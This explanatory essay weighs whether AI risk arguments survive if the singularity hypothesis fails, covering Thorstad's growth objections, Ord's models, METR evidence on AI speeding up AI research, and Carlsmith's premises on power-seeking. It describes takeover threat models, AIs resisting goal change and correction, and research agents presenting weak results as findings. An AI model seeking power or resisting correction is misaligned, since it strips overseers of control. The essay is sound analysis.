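# If the Singularity Hypothesis Fails: Which Conclusions About AI Risk Lose Support

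## What the singularity hypothesis claims and what has been inferred from it

The singularity hypothesis claims that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds humans, causing a discontinuity in human history. Much of the worry that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity developed around this claim, as did four beliefs that often accompany that worry: that action is extremely urgent, that people will get few or no chances to correct their mistakes, that a single system or group could take over the world, and that humanity is passing through a short period of unusual danger, which makes the work of surviving it astronomically valuable.

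In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or otherwise stops behaving normally. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) relays an account of a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history. Von Neumann thought that accelerating technology was approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people had known them. Vinge supposed that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, but for Vinge the essence of the singularity was the creation of intellects greater than human ones.

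The mechanism comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind."

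The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good's reasoning depends on the step repeating, with each system building another that is better than itself at building AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. In that sense it has already begun, since researchers have used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, design a faster way of multiplying matrices and write code for new AI systems. Both sides therefore accept that AI can help build AI, but they disagree about how fast capabilities grow once it does.

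### Thorstad's definition

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) breaks the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that this quantity's growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history.

The quantity that is supposed to grow is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a coherent idea, or that machines will ever have much of it. Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that the idea is coherent and that machines will have much of it, and disputes the claim about growth.

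The singularity hypothesis predicts a discontinuity in which machines become far more intelligent than humans. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. On some accounts, such machines could copy every living person into digital form if all goes well, or make humanity extinct or irrelevant whenever they chose if all goes badly. Accelerating growth in intelligence has to last long enough to reach that level, and Thorstad believes that defenders of the hypothesis have not given good enough reasons to expect such growth.

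### The growth curves

Whether growth counts as accelerating depends on how it is measured. A growth rate usually means relative growth, the percentage change, so going from 1 unit to 2 is the same rate as going from 2 to 4. Less often it means absolute growth, the number of units added, so going from 1 to 2 is the same rate as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so it accelerates only in the absolute sense.

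One equation that economists often use, dA/dt = kA^r, covers most of the cases. Here A is the capability of an AI system, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability affects further progress. When r is 0, growth is linear, so the system gains the same amount every year. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the speed of progress, and growth is hyperbolic, which means that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

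Exponential growth is often gradual. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. That would be extraordinary, but much less sudden than the break most defenders of the hypothesis describe, so most of them have used hyperbolic models.

The best known of these comes from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 6* (Katja Grace, 2014), a post for a reading group on the book, gives its basic formula: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance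 stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom's model has recalcitrance falling as 1/I, so that each gain makes the next one easier. The rate of change is then proportional to I², and growth becomes hyperbolic. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

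An older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, makes it easier to see how something could reach infinity on a particular date. Suppose computing speed takes two years to double, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the research. Doubling the speed of the computers doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, and by then infinitely many doublings have taken place.

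Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects growth to reach infinity. Users of these models think that a hyperbola may fit a long stretch of growth before some limit slows it. Ord uses "singular growth" for any growth that would reach infinity at a finite date, of which hyperbolic growth is the most familiar kind, and distinguishes it from growth that is merely super-exponential. A system that improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after would be growing super-exponentially, since its percentage rate keeps rising, but if the pattern continued it would not reach infinity at any finite date.

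Most growth ends up following a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, slows as it nears a ceiling, and flattens. In the equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, the subtracted term is negligible while A is far below the ceiling K and cancels the growth when A reaches it. Thorstad's example is human population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 paper fitted a hyperbola to the trend and projected that population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The early part of a logistic curve is hard to distinguish from exponential or hyperbolic growth.

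### From fast growth to catastrophe

The best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, starts from the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad credits the argument to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute to hasten the singularity and later became one of the most prominent people warning against it.

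The argument begins with a rapid rise to superintelligence. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff, and sorts takeoffs by length: minutes to days for a fast one, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Many people use the terms more loosely, calling anything up to a few months fast and anything lasting years slow. Bostrom expects a fast or moderate takeoff. Grace explains his reasoning: human-level AI will attract much more money and talent, and at some point, called the crossover, the system's own work will start to drive most of its improvement, creating a feedback loop. Grace, a sympathetic reader of Bostrom's book, found the case for this weak.

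Speed then gives one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition. Whether a lead grows depends on the shape of the curve. Growth in Bostrom's model is hyperbolic, so when the leader has improved a thousandfold, a rival 10.4 months behind on the same curve has only doubled, and the leader is 500 times ahead. If both projects instead grow exponentially, doubling every two years, the same delay always leaves the leader about 35 percent ahead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made much the same point in the comments under Grace's next post, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

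A project with such a lead could use it to stop everyone else from catching up, and so form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The term is neutral, and would cover a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

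To conclude that the outcome would be bad, the argument also needs two claims about goals, both of which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, and becoming more intelligent would not change that goal. This is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom does not infer from it that every goal is equally easy to build in. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for achieving almost any final goal. An agent that wants to count sand has a reason to keep existing so that it can keep counting. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals,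 since it would stop counting if it no longer cared about sand.

Together, these claims describe a machine that has unchallengeable power, probably has goals its makers did not intend, and has reasons to resist those makers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that without major corrective measures humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe. Only the early part of the argument concerns growth. Whether orthogonality and instrumental convergence are true does not depend on how fast AI improves.

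### Where the four conclusions attach

The case for urgency depends partly on the speed of the takeoff. If AI goes from human-level to superintelligent in days, any safeguard has to be ready before the takeoff starts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that the world would have to settle many questions at once, including the rights of digital beings, far faster than human institutions are designed to work. But urgency also depends on when the takeoff begins, so even a takeoff lasting one week gives little reason to hurry today if it is a century away.

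The expectation that there will be few chances to correct mistakes rests on three arguments. A fast takeoff would leave people less time to watch somewhat dangerous systems go wrong and learn from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that there would be no time for "slow trial and error." A singleton would remove another safeguard. Bostrom observes that in a world of many states, a state that adopts ruinous policies falls behind its competitors, its neighbours may step in, and some of its people leave. None of that can happen when there is only one power. An AI with a reason to protect its goals would also resist correction, and this argument does not depend on growth.

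Takeover by one actor is another name for a decisive strategic advantage. Of the four conclusions, it is most directly tied to the shape of the growth curve.

The idea that the period of peril will be brief comes from the last step in this chain, the formation of a singleton. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable, because it could prevent challenges from arising, and that a good one could end arms races and other dangers that rival powers cannot end by themselves. On this view, humanity faces a short period that ends either in catastrophe or with little risk remaining. Philosophers call the general form of this idea the time of perils hypothesis, and some of the largest estimates of the value of reducing existential risk depend on it.

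The same links appear in recent work by people who do not accept the whole chain. Ord lists several reasons why rapid self-improvement would be dangerous. It would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand events. This makes the case for urgency more exact, since what matters is the relative pace of the two. A single unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, could deliberately corrupt all of its successors. Larger jumps in ability between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Both of these reasons bear on correction, though the danger to successors comes from letting AI build AI and would exist even if progress were slow. Finally, the gap between a leader and a rival a few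 months behind would widen, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. Ord's list includes nothing like the brief period of peril, which requires a further claim about how safe the world will be afterwards.

Ord told Robert Wiblin, in an interview recorded in July 2026, that recursive self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule it out. Someone can hold that view and still accept the list of dangers, because losing one argument for a conclusion does not refute the conclusion. If growth turns out to be slower than Bostrom supposed, the argument from rapid growth no longer supports the belief that one system could take over. Anyone who held the belief only for that reason should hold it less firmly, but there may be other reasons for it. Thorstad writes only that arguments for existential risk that do without the hypothesis "will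 need to work harder." How much harder depends partly on how AI progresses without an explosion. Ord considers a case in which self-improvement makes progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, which Ord thinks would already introduce many of the dangers.

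## How the growth-rate objections stand, and the ways the hypothesis could fail

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow as fast as the singularity hypothesis requires. He accepts that such growth is physically possible, but considers it unlikely enough that defenders of the hypothesis need strong evidence, and he thinks they have not produced enough. The objections matter most for the boldest version of the hypothesis, in which growth would reach infinity at a finite date, and much less for the weaker claim that AI progress will run several times faster than it used to.

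### Extraordinary claims

The most general objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that a reasonable person would think it unlikely before seeing the evidence for it. The singularity hypothesis is extraordinary in this sense because few quantities grow for long as fast as it requires. Some suggestive considerations are therefore not enough to make it probable.

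Thorstad thinks the two best-known philosophical defences offer little more than that. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single, early point on the curve, from a time when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such machines. Bostrom describes several ways in which AI might improve quickly around the human level, such as training it on the whole Library of Congress or running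 it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think they would add up to superintelligence, particularly as humanity has long had the Library of Congress.

The best reply is that accelerating growth has a long precedent. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that, over the last million years, the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which makes growth hyperbolic. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and the resulting technology supports more people. The loop weakened when richer societies stopped having more children, which is why the 1960 forecast of an infinite population by 2026 failed. AI could restart it, because a company can copy software that does research much faster than a family can raise a human researcher.

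This history makes a period of accelerating growth less improbable than Thorstad suggests. It does not support endless growth, since the hyperbolic growth that Kremer described stopped after a million years.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain live deeper and are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

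The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity roughly every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the doubling continued only because companies put in far more labour and money. Thorstad expects AI systems that do research to face the same problem, because good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking for them. Even a small decline in research productivity with each round of self-improvement becomes a large one after many rounds.

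The chip figure disposes of one of Bostrom's assumptions. Bostrom justified his hyperbolic curve by supposing that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant research effort, and the effort was nowhere near constant. But diminishing returns do not rule out hyperbolic growth, because a strong enough feedback loop can outrun them. Ord shows how, starting from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

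dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles the work. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model grows more slowly than exponentially, much as Thorstad argues.

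Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of its software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A, where C is the stock of computing power. Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^r from the previous section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold. If AI has fully automated research and computing power is fixed, growth is hyperbolic only if the returns to research effort (λ/β in Jones's notation) exceed one.

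Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Ideas are getting harder to find, yet r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many fit into less than eight years. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, and there is no explosion. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on how steep the diminishing returns are compared with the strength of the feedback.

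The eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity is compatible with an intelligence explosion, as long as the thing that improves can also do the research. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or a little over four doublings, while the transistor count doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If each doubling of the transistor count had also doubled research effort, as in Solomonoff's model, effort would have grown far faster than diminishing returns required, and progress would have accelerated. Chips could not do their own research in those years, so this calculation cannot show what would have happened if they could.

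Ord cautions that the software model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with more and more researchers running on the same chips, not in how intelligent each researcher is. AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, so the model may understate what is possible, but the model leaves that part of the problem unsolved.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest steps in a process limit its overall speed. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot. The whole algorithm can then become at most ten times faster, however much the nine-tenths speeds up. Improving AI hardware requires mining materials, building factories and supplying large amounts of energy, and it isn't plausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

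The bottleneck objection is strong against unlimited growth but weak against a large speed-up. The example limits the speed-up to a factor of ten, the same as in Ord's case of a decade of progress every year, which already looks dangerous. Someone can accept everything Thorstad writes about bottlenecks and still expect a speed-up of that size.

The software model also avoids some of the slow steps, because it assumes no new chips. The remaining constraint is mainly the computing power that researchers need for experiments. More AI labour will not help much if there is too little computing power to test new ideas quickly. How serious this is depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. A researcher at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered what it would mean if staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were producing eight times as much code.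 In a standard economic model in which coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, total output per researcher rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The other standard models the researcher tried all gave more than a doubling. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no longer than necessary, which is generous for AI-written code. It also measures output per researcher, and doubling that would not necessarily double the speed at which a company improves its models.

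Any process of growth eventually meets physical limits, if other limits don't stop it first. Moore's law is slowing partly because the narrowest transistors are only about ten atoms wide, and partly because chips overheat and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet limits of this kind.

Defenders of the hypothesis mostly agree that growth will end, but they dispute where the limits lie. Ord lists several possibilities. There may be a limit to what any mind can work out, or to how much intelligence a given amount of energy and matter can support. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have much lower limits. AI may run short of training data about things that people seldom write down, or the first self-improving system may be too weak to get far. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these points. The physics of transistors shows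 that growth will end, but gives little idea whether it will end just above the human level or far beyond it.

### Intelligence and computing power

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than quantities such as computing power and transistor counts. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that the computing power used for chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs had grown exponentially, while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad also points out that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and few people would agree that they have.

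Ord replies that the linear progress in chess and Go depends on the scale used to measure it. Strength at both games is usually measured by Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of ten to one, and a player 800 points above has odds of a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points every ten years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. So the chess and Go results do not show that progress was linear in any deeper sense.

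The reply helps the singularity hypothesis less than it seems to, because the odds are no better a measure of intelligence than the rating is. Gregory Lewis makes the general point in *General capability* (2026) that there is no scale of AI capability on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Claims that AI is improving exponentially therefore have the same weakness as claims that it is improving linearly. Thorstad asks anyone who accepts the 33 million figure to explain what kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why more of it would bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI. Neither question has a settled answer.

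Changing the scale also makes no difference to the boldest forecast, that a quantity will reach infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, but if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Defenders of this forecast need evidence of such growth on at least one of the two scales.

### Why the length of each round matters

Ord adds an objection that Thorstad does not make, and it is more damaging to infinite growth than any of the five. The equation dA/dt = kA^r treats self-improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain instantly helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design, train and release a better system before it can help to build another. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

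When progress comes in rounds, no finite number of rounds can reach infinity, however large the gains. The rule dA/dt = A² produces a hyperbola if growth is continuous. If the same gain arrives in steps of equal length, growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds, each shorter than the last, with the lengths shrinking quickly enough that their total is finite.

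Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold: the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time, and capability would grow without limit if the rounds went on for ever. Rounds that take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years. Rounds that take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on have no finite total, so only finitely many of them finish by any given date. If the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by two to the power of its present level, capability grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability, then capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

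Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as designing the successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines. Designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months. Rewriting the software tools around a finished model can take seconds, but a fixed model that keeps rewriting its own tools will soon run out of useful changes. Self-improvement could greatly shorten many of these loops, but each would still have some minimum length.

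If each round of improvement has a minimum length, Ord expects growth to pass through four phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, each round gets shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows and capability levels off as it nears a ceiling.

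Growth of this sort can still be extremely fast. If each round took a minimum of one month and doubled capability, capability could rise 4,096-fold in a year, while Bostrom's hyperbola takes almost 18 months to rise a thousandfold. Knowing whether growth is singular is therefore less useful than one might expect for judging how quickly people would have to deal with it.

### The four growth cases

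There are four broad ways in which AI capability could grow from here, and they affect the conclusions about AI risk differently.

| Growth case | What happens |
|---|---|
| Singular growth | Progress follows a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date, and keeps to it until capability is many orders of magnitude higher. |
| Super-exponential growth that later levels off | The percentage growth rate rises for a while as AI takes over research. It then stops rising, and eventually capability flattens. |
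| Constant speed-up | Progress keeps its old shape but runs faster by a fixed factor, for example ten years of progress in each year. |
| Growth at or below the present trend | AI improves about as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, or more slowly. |

In practice, singular growth differs from super-exponential growth that levels off in how far the acceleration goes before something stops it.

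The objections are strongest against singular growth, which is also the claim with the lowest prior probability. It requires every bottleneck to give way, the generation time to approach zero, ideas not to get harder to find too quickly, and capability to stay well below any ceiling. If any one of these conditions fails, singular growth ends.

The claim that growth will be super-exponential and then level off still holds in a weaker form after these objections. Bottlenecks and physical limits cause the leveling off, so they do not refute the claim. The dispute is about how long the acceleration lasts and how much capability rises in the meantime. If λ is smaller than β and computing power is fixed, the software loop never accelerates. If λ is larger, the loop might accelerate for several years or reach a ceiling within months.

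A constant speed-up requires much less. It is compatible with the tenfold limit in Thorstad's bottleneck example and with doubts about whether intelligence can grow hyperbolically. Its effects could still be very large. Thorstad treated a thousandfold rise over twenty years as too slow for an intelligence explosion, but at ten times the speed the same rise would take two years. Diminishing returns count against a constant speed-up, because in Jones's model a single increase in research effort produces a burst of progress that gradually fades. To sustain a tenfold pace, research effort would have to keep growing ten times as fast as before, and AI labour might or might not supply that.

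None of the objections counts against growth at or below the present trend, which is roughly what we should expect if Thorstad's arguments are right. AI could still reach and pass human ability at that rate, but people would have much more warning.

Two recent philosophy papers draw a similar line between extreme and more modest versions of the hypothesis. In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author separate a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety, that the arguments for it are much stronger, and that the objections to it are much less compelling. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews the philosophical critics and reaches a similar conclusion, that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but it is credible that recursive self-improvement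 could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. Both papers suggest that refuting the strong hypothesis would not settle the question of AI risk.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

When Thorstad published his objections in 2024, there was little direct evidence about how much AI was helping to improve AI. There is much more now. The closest examination of a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

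Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for this drop. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

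How much of the acceleration comes from AI doing research is a separate question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. It attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress without any feedback loop, and the gain may not be repeated.

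*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding bears most directly on Thorstad's objections, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic itself told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

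The most widely used measure of general progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor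 of 2.3 in either direction.

Ord warns against reading too much into time horizons, even accurate ones. They behave like the average time between a machine's failures, which goes to infinity if the machine becomes perfectly reliable, even though its success rate has only risen to 100 percent. An infinite time horizon would show that a system never fails at the kinds of task in METR's collection, however long they are. The system could still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, which the tasks do not test. A graph of time horizons could therefore go to infinity on a particular date without a singularity in general intelligence.

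There is some evidence that the missing abilities matter. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. This works best when a computer can check the answer, which it can't readily do for a choice of research question. Newsroom America reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI improves much more slowly at some parts of research than at others, the slow parts will increasingly limit the overall pace, as Thorstad's bottleneck argument holds.

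Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the whole research process. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave each question to an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

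The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human researchers had chosen. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. The human graders gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

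Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Both models are older than the ones now available. But METR's November tests with AI-designed evaluations point to the same weakness, so it had not disappeared by then. The weakness suggests that AI now speeds up research mainly by doing the parts that people can specify and check, while people still supply most of the judgment. That is enough for a constant speed-up, but an accelerating loop would probably need AI to take over the judgment too, or enough human judgment to direct a rapidly growing amount of AI labour.

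None of this shows which growth case the world is in. A doubled pace would appear early in singular growth, early in a super-exponential curve that will soon flatten, or after a constant twofold speed-up. Growth could even still be on the earlier trend, if the doubling is temporary or a product of the benchmarks. Thorstad complained that Chalmers had inferred the shape of a whole curve from one point. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. This is equally a problem for people who see the present acceleration as the start of a singularity and for people who see it as a blip.

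Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply about each. The link from better AI to more research labour is much stronger than Davidson had thought, since moderate gains in capability produced a large increase in useful work. The link from more labour to more total research effort is somewhat stronger. Progress roughly doubled although growth in computing power did not speed up, which refutes the view that scarce computing power would cancel almost any gain from extra labour, though scarcity could still become a serious constraint later. The link from more effort to better AI, where diminishing returns appear, is only a little stronger. Davidson concludes that acceleration after full automation is more likely than it had seemed, but that it "still could go either way."

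Earlier estimates of the size of an explosion also fall between the extremes. MacAskill guessed in 2025 that self-improvement would compress three to five years of AI progress into one, and gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger explosion. Davidson (2025) estimated a 60 percent chance that an explosion driven by software alone would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These are uncertain judgments, and the newer evidence has probably raised them. They describe a large but limited burst of progress, closer to a constant speed-up or to super-exponential growth that levels off than to Bostrom's hyperbola. Even if no acceleration follows, Davidson now expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, a pace he says "we can't handle."

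## How catastrophic AI risk can survive without a singularity

People worried about AI were separating its dangers from the intelligence explosion long before Thorstad published his objections. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the machine learning researcher Krakovna (2015) complained that sceptics often dismissed the explosion as science fiction and concluded that there was little to worry about. Krakovna thought an explosion fairly likely, but expected general AI to pose an existential risk even without one. Krakovna argued that companies and governments would still want the most powerful AI they could build, and that it would still be hard to give a machine a goal that covered everything people care about. A system with internet access could also copy itself onto thousands of computers, which would make it very hard to shut down.

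In the LessWrong forum post *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, AlexMennen (2017) added that AI might become good at gaining power before it becomes good at building better AI. It might find a weakness in human defences that no person would think of, or be much better at other kinds of engineering than at programming AI. It might also choose not to build a more capable successor, because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals. AlexMennen expected such an AI to have a smaller advantage over people and a greater chance of failing.

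### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) turned the worry into an argument with six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | How growth matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what it could do with more power. | 65% | Needs enough progress by 2070. The present trend would probably do. |
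| 2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems. | 80% | Needs no particular growth rate. |
| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | Needs no particular growth rate, though fast growth leaves less time to solve the problem. |
| 4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Slow growth makes it less likely, because people get more warning. |
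| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | Slow growth makes it less likely. |
| 6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | Needs no particular growth rate. |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The exact figure deserves little trust, because Carlsmith got results from about 1 to about 40 percent by using high and low values for the premises.

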